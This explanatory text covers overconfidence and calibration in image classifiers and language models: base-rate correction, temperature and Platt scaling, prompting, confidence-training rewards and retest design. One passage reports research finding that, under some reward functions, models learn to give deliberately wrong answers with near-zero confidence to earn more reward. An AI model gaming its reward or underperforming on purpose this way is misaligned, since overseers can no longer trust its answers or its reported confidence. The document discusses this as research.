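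Earlier work showed that an image classifier can be very confident about an image unlike any in its training data. In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune repeatedly altered images and kept the changes that raised a network's score for a chosen class. Some of the resulting images looked like static or abstract patterns to people, but the networks classified them as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence.

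One reason is that a standard classifier has to divide 100% among the classes it was trained on, so it can't output "none of these". In 2019, Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that many common networks give some class almost 100% confidence when an input is far enough from the training data. Far from the data, the gap between class scores grows roughly in proportion to distance. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives 88% confidence. At twice the distance, the gap is about 4 and confidence is about 98%. At five times, the gap is about 10 and confidence is above 99.99%.

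Researchers have since trained classifiers to spread their confidence evenly over all classes when given unrelated images. Other methods flag inputs that are far from the training data. These methods can fail on kinds of unfamiliar input that their designers didn't anticipate.

This result differs from the human illusion of validity. Someone who calls Steve a librarian can point to the shyness and tidiness that fit the stereotype. The abstract patterns contain features that raise the network's score for a class, but they don't look like anything familiar to people, so people's ratings of resemblance would not predict the network's confidence. The network was also given no information about how reliable the image was, so the result doesn't show that it ignored such information.

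### Testing a suspected cue

None of these studies varied both a cue and the reliability of the evidence. A tester could do this with the numerical cases about engineers and lawyers, in which the correct probability of "engineer" falls from 60% to 37% when the files become less reliable. Each file would have two versions, one in common words and one in unusual words with the same meaning. The prompt would state that the wording is unrelated to the person's job, so the correct probabilities would be the same for both versions.

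If the model gives a higher probability for the common wording, the wording affects its confidence. To check that familiarity is the reason, the tester should use many pairs of wordings and measure the token probability of each description separately. If the model's probability also falls by much less than 23 points when the files become less reliable, it has the equivalent of an illusion of validity, with familiar wording taking the place of a stereotype.

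## Correcting the mismatch and checking the correction

Correcting the illusion of validity means making confidence depend less on resemblance and more on how accurate a prediction can be given the evidence. Lowering every confidence figure can reduce overconfidence, but predictions that fit a stereotype will still get more confidence than the rest, even when the evidence is poor.

### Starting from the base rate

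In their 1977 report on expert forecasts, Kahneman and Tversky proposed a five-step procedure for correcting an intuitive prediction of a number:

1. Choose a reference class of similar cases.
2. Find or estimate the average outcome in that class and how widely outcomes vary.
3. Ask the expert for an intuitive prediction.
4. Estimate ρ, the correlation between such predictions and actual outcomes.
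5. Start from the class average and move towards the intuitive prediction in proportion to ρ.

The last step uses the formula

corrected prediction = average + ρ × (intuitive prediction − average)

Suppose a counsellor reads a glowing description of a new student and predicts a grade point average of 3.5. The college average is 2.5, and 90% of students get between 1.5 and 3.5. If the counsellor's past predictions correlated 0.3 with grades, the corrected prediction is 2.5 + 0.3 × (3.5 − 2.5), or 2.8.

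The counsellor can also calculate a range for the student's grade by multiplying the width of the class's range by √(1 − ρ²). The class's 90% range is 2 points wide, so the student's is 1.9 points wide, from 1.85 to 3.75. The description narrows the range by only 5%.

The fourth step is the hardest, because few experts keep records of their predictions. Kahneman and Tversky suggested asking experts how often they could tell which of two cases would turn out better. If they answer with a share s, then 2s − 1 is a crude estimate of ρ. For a counsellor who could rank 65% of pairs correctly, the estimate is 0.3. This shortcut tends to correct too much. If predictions and grades follow a joint normal distribution, that 65% implies a correlation of about 0.45, and the corrected prediction would be 2.95. But experts may overestimate how many pairs they could rank correctly, because outcomes seem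 more predictable in hindsight.

If an expert objects that the intuitive prediction already allowed for uncertainty, an analyst can ask what share of students would have made a stronger impression and what share get grades above the predicted 3.5. If both answers are 5%, the prediction matched the impression and made no allowance for uncertainty. Another objection is that corrected predictions almost never identify exceptional cases. Kahneman and Tversky replied that a fallible predictor can identify a few only by wrongly labelling many ordinary cases as exceptional.

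The same method works for categories. The earlier formula for the misplaced personality files has the same form, and it uses the base rate as the average and the chance that a file is correct in place of ρ.

This procedure corrects the illusion of validity directly, because the size of the correction depends on how accurate such predictions are, not on how well the description fits. Kahneman and Tversky had used it enough to know that it was feasible, but they acknowledged that nobody had systematically evaluated it.

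### Listing reasons against an answer

A simpler remedy is to think of reasons why the answer might be wrong. Writing down one such reason modestly improved people's calibration in the experiment by Koriat and colleagues described earlier. In another of their experiments, 73 volunteers answered ten questions normally, then answered ten more after listing and rating every reason they could find for and against both possible answers. Their calibration improved markedly, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they gave with at least 90% confidence.

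But people's confidence still depended on the evidence for the answer they had chosen. It correlated .56 with the total strength of the reasons for that answer, .03 with the reasons for the rejected answer and .00 with the reasons against the chosen one. Listing objections reduced overconfidence, apparently by lowering confidence in general, but it didn't make people weigh the evidence evenly, since strong objections lowered confidence no more than weak ones.

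Training with feedback has a similar limit. Koriat and colleagues describe a program in which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people feedback on their calibration after each of 11 sessions of 200 questions. Almost all the improvement came after the first session, and it did not carry over to tasks with different content. People had probably learned to make simple adjustments to the confidence levels they reported.

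### Rescaling a model's confidence

Developers can make the same kind of adjustment to a model's confidence without changing the model. The most common method is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each confidence figure by a constant T. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) applies it to stated confidence:

ln(ĉ / (1 − ĉ)) = ln(c / (1 − c)) / T

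Here c is the original confidence and ĉ the rescaled one. A temperature of 3 lowers a confidence of 99% to 82% and a confidence of 80% to 61%. Developers choose the temperature that gives the best calibration on a set of questions with known answers.

Temperature scaling can greatly reduce average miscalibration. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), which tests language models as content moderators, the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and rescaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. But it did not change the order of the confidence figures, so discrimination stayed the same. In an extreme case from *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), the best temperature for a model's stated confidence on medical questions was about 48. Rescaling compressed the figures from a range of 50% to 100% into a range of 50% to 62%, in the same order as before.

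Temperature scaling moves every stated confidence towards 50% but never past it. A model that is right 20% of the time and always states more than 50% confidence will therefore remain at least 30 points overconfident. Platt scaling avoids this by multiplying the log-odds by one constant and adding another. When Zhao and colleagues rescaled the stated confidence of Llama 3.2 3B on trivia questions, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 57 to 30 points, and Platt scaling reduced it to less than 1.

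Neither method can make confidence depend on information that didn't originally affect it. Suppose a model judges only by resemblance and always gives puzzle-lovers an 80% chance of being engineers and cyclists a 50% chance. As in the earlier test, both traits are equally strong evidence, and either 90% or 20% of the files contain the right description.

| Trait | Files with the right description | Correct probability | Original answer | Temperature of 2 | Best Platt scaling |
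|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 90% | 60% | 80% | 67% | 48% |
| Puzzles | 20% | 37% | 80% | 67% | 48% |
| Cycling | 90% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| Cycling | 20% | 37% | 50% | 50% | 48% |

The model gave 80% to both puzzle-lovers, so any rescaling gives both the same new figure, although their correct probabilities differ by 23 points. A temperature of 2 still gives the puzzle-lovers a higher probability than the cyclists for no good reason. Platt scaling removes that difference only by giving everyone 48%, the average of the correct probabilities. The answers are then perfectly calibrated but contain no information about any individual.

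Rescaling also doesn't help a model that responds partly to resemblance and partly to accuracy. In the regression from the earlier test, temperature scaling divides both slopes by T. If both slopes are 0.5, a temperature of 2 reduces them to 0.25. A temperature of 0.5 raises them to 1, which is ideal for the correct log-odds but not for resemblance.

A developer who knows which sources are unreliable can do better by fitting a separate correction for each level of reliability. In the table, this would give the correct answers, 60% for the reliable files and 37% for the unreliable ones. But this method requires enough past outcomes at each level, and the corrections may not work on other datasets. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) notes that even a single temperature generalises poorly to other datasets.

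### Changing the prompt

A user who can't rescale a model's confidence can still change the prompt, for example by asking for the base rate first, as Kahneman and Tversky's procedure does. Jhang tried this with eight short stories that gave a base rate and the accuracy of some evidence. The prompt asked for a starting probability, the shift due to the evidence and a final estimate. It also told the model not to just copy the background percentages.

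With the prompt, the average error fell from 24 to 17 percentage points in Nemotron 3.5, a model with 120 billion parameters, but rose from 16 to 25 in GPT-4o mini, from 11 to 15 in Gemma 4 26B and from 26 to 27 in Qwen3-8B. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b made almost no errors with or without the prompt. Most of the answers were on unusual scales, such as 0 to 13, which may have added to the errors.

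Jhang's main study, published in November 2026, tested whether asking for several estimates reduces bias. Six set-ups of recent models gave either one answer or five weighted estimates, which Jhang then averaged. The base-rate experiment used 20 new scenarios. In one version, a test detected 90% of positive cases but also flagged 10% of negative ones, and the base rate was 1%, 10% or 30%. The correct probabilities after a positive test are 8%, 50% and 79%.

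When asked for one answer, all six set-ups responded to the base rate almost perfectly, with slopes close to 1, so there was no base-rate neglect to correct. Asking for five estimates instead increased the average error by 1.0 point in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.65 points in Qwen3-8B, and hardly changed it in the others.

A follow-up used four models that made larger errors on problems of this kind.

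| Request | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One answer | 5.1 |
| Arithmetic in steps, then an answer | 0.8 |
| Five estimates | 7.8 |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.5 |

Asking for weights made the estimates themselves worse. Once a model had given five weighted estimates, it made almost no difference whether Jhang used the weights to average them.

Using five estimates did help with a different problem, in which prompts described the same results as either successes or failures. With weighted estimates, the average error fell from 7.9 to 2.1 points, mostly because Gemma 4 26B improved a lot. Working in steps reduced the error to zero, so having the model do the arithmetic is the better remedy when a problem states its numbers. It's still unclear what to do with a personality sketch, which has no stated likelihood ratio.

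The user can do part of the calculation instead. They can ask the model how likely a man is to be an engineer if the description is certainly his, then use the formula for the misplaced files to allow for the base rate and the chance of a mix-up. The result is only as good as the estimate of reliability, and the models in the two-urn game often treated reports as either perfect or worthless.

Asking a model for rival answers is the nearest equivalent to asking a person for reasons their answer might be wrong. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a method that separates confidence from answering. The model estimates how many of ten questions it could answer correctly, and answers them in a separate conversation. The table gives the average ECE, in points, over nine sets of science questions.

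| Model | Answer and confidence together | Several guesses with probabilities | Confidence without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 17.9 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 16.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 21.7 | 13.2 |

The paper swaps the averages for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, so the table uses averages recalculated from the paper's results for each subject.

Separating confidence from answering gave every model its lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), but part of the gain came from lower confidence on everything. On college biology, where Llama and Claude got about 90% right, Llama's ECE rose from 1 point to 17 and Claude's from 4 to 17. Only GPT-4o's confidence tracked question difficulty noticeably better than before. Xu and colleagues also found that models stated less confidence when told to answer as a layman, although their accuracy stayed about the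 same. Such an instruction could make an overconfident model look better calibrated without improving its judgment.

### Training a model to report its accuracy

Developers can also train a model to state better confidence figures. A common method rewards it after each answer with

R = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the stated confidence. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating c = p. That expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², so it is also higher for answers that are more likely to be right.

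A small change to the reward can undo this. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that a model can get a higher reward under some reward functions by deliberately answering wrongly. If the penalty for miscalibration is three times as large, the best expected reward for an answer with a 30% chance of being right is 0.3 − 3 × 0.3 × 0.7, or −0.33. A deliberately wrong answer given with almost no confidence gets a higher reward, about zero. Tan and colleagues found that models can learn to do this on some questions in realistic datasets.

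Even with a sound reward, the improvement may be superficial. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes training Qwen3-8B on mathematics with the reward R. ECE fell, but discrimination did not improve. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

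The paper traces this to the model's behavior before training, when it gave less than 50% confidence to fewer than 5% of its answers. A model can learn only from the confidence levels it produces, so this one had few chances to learn that low confidence scores better on hard questions.

To correct the mismatch, the researchers first teach the model to use the whole confidence scale. The model answers each question 50 times, and each reply gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the reply's own score (100% if correct, 0% if wrong). If the model is right 60% of the time, the target is 80% for its correct replies and 30% for its wrong ones. The researchers also balance the training data so that every target value appears equally often. Adding this stage improved both calibration and discrimination with five different training methods.

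Another approach is to train the model so that agreement among its answers reflects accuracy, as in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026). This improved calibration and discrimination, including on new datasets. But agreement is unsuitable for questions like the one about Steve, where even the best answer is often wrong.

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (September 2026) trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The training questions covered science, medicine or arithmetic, and the test questions came from other topics within the same subject. The correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged .04 before training and .73 after it. Part of this difference may come from how confidence was measured, because the models stated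 it in words before training, whereas the researchers read it from the models' internal activity afterwards.

Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with two things. One was accuracy, which they defined as the probability the model gave to the right option. The other was consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Here H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, using natural logarithms, and M is the number of options. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 88%, but its accuracy is 1% if the favoured option is wrong.

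On arithmetic questions similar to those in its training, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated .99 with accuracy and .84 with consistency. On medical questions from topics not in its training, it correlated .81 with accuracy and .94 with consistency. The model was badly overconfident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. Across all ten models, the less a question resembled the training questions, the more confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy.

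The models seem to have learned how well they do on familiar kinds of question. On other kinds, they seem to have based their confidence on how strongly they favoured one answer. If a stereotype makes a model favour the same wrong answer every time, this training may not lower its confidence outside the subjects it was trained on. The study didn't test this directly, and it covered only small models answering factual questions without reasoning first.

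### Testing the corrected model again

The tester should settle on the temperature, prompt or trained model before the retest, then give the original and corrected versions the same new cases. The retest should follow the same protocol but use cases from a new domain. For example, if the developers made the correction using cases about engineers and lawyers, the tester could use football results. Feedback training for people, fitted temperatures and trained confidence all worked less well on unfamiliar material, so a retest on similar cases could make a correction look better than it is.

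The retest should report average overconfidence, discrimination and both slopes from the regression. The next table shows these measures for the four cases about puzzle-lovers and cyclists, with equal numbers of each. Overconfidence here is the average stated probability of "engineer" minus the share of people who are engineers. The original model has a slope of 0.5 for both resemblance and the correct log-odds.

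| Version | Overconfidence | Discrimination | Slope for resemblance | Slope for correct log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 points | 56% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All answers shifted down | 0 | 56% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 48% every time | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Real correction | 2 points | 62% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Ideal judge | 0 | 62% | 0 | 1 |

A tester who measured only overconfidence would rank the real correction below two cosmetic ones. One shifts all the answers down, which leaves both slopes and discrimination unchanged. The other answers 48% every time, which removes the effect of resemblance but also any response to accuracy. Because the evidence is weak, even the ideal judge's discrimination is only 62%, so the tester should compare the corrected model's discrimination with 62%, not 100%.

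A correction succeeds if the slope for resemblance falls close to 0, the slope for the correct log-odds rises close to 1, and neither discrimination nor the accuracy of the model's choices gets worse. Average overconfidence should also be close to 0. The tester should set thresholds in advance, for example a slope of at most 0.1 for resemblance and at least 0.8 for the correct log-odds. If only overconfidence or ECE improves, the correction has not fixed the mismatch.

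A useful comparison is with the original model's answers, rescaled to have the same average as the corrected model's. If the corrected model's slopes are no better than those of the rescaled answers, the correction has achieved no more than simple rescaling would have.

The retest needs about 113 cases to detect a change of 0.2 in the slope for the correct log-odds. This assumes five replies per condition, the same variability as in the earlier design, and unrelated errors in the two versions. If both versions tend to make the same errors, the retest needs fewer cases.

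The tester should also repeat the comparison using the plain-language cases, in case the model has only learned to calculate with stated reliabilities. If the slopes improve only in the original domain, the correction is still useful there, but developers should test it again before relying on it elsewhere.
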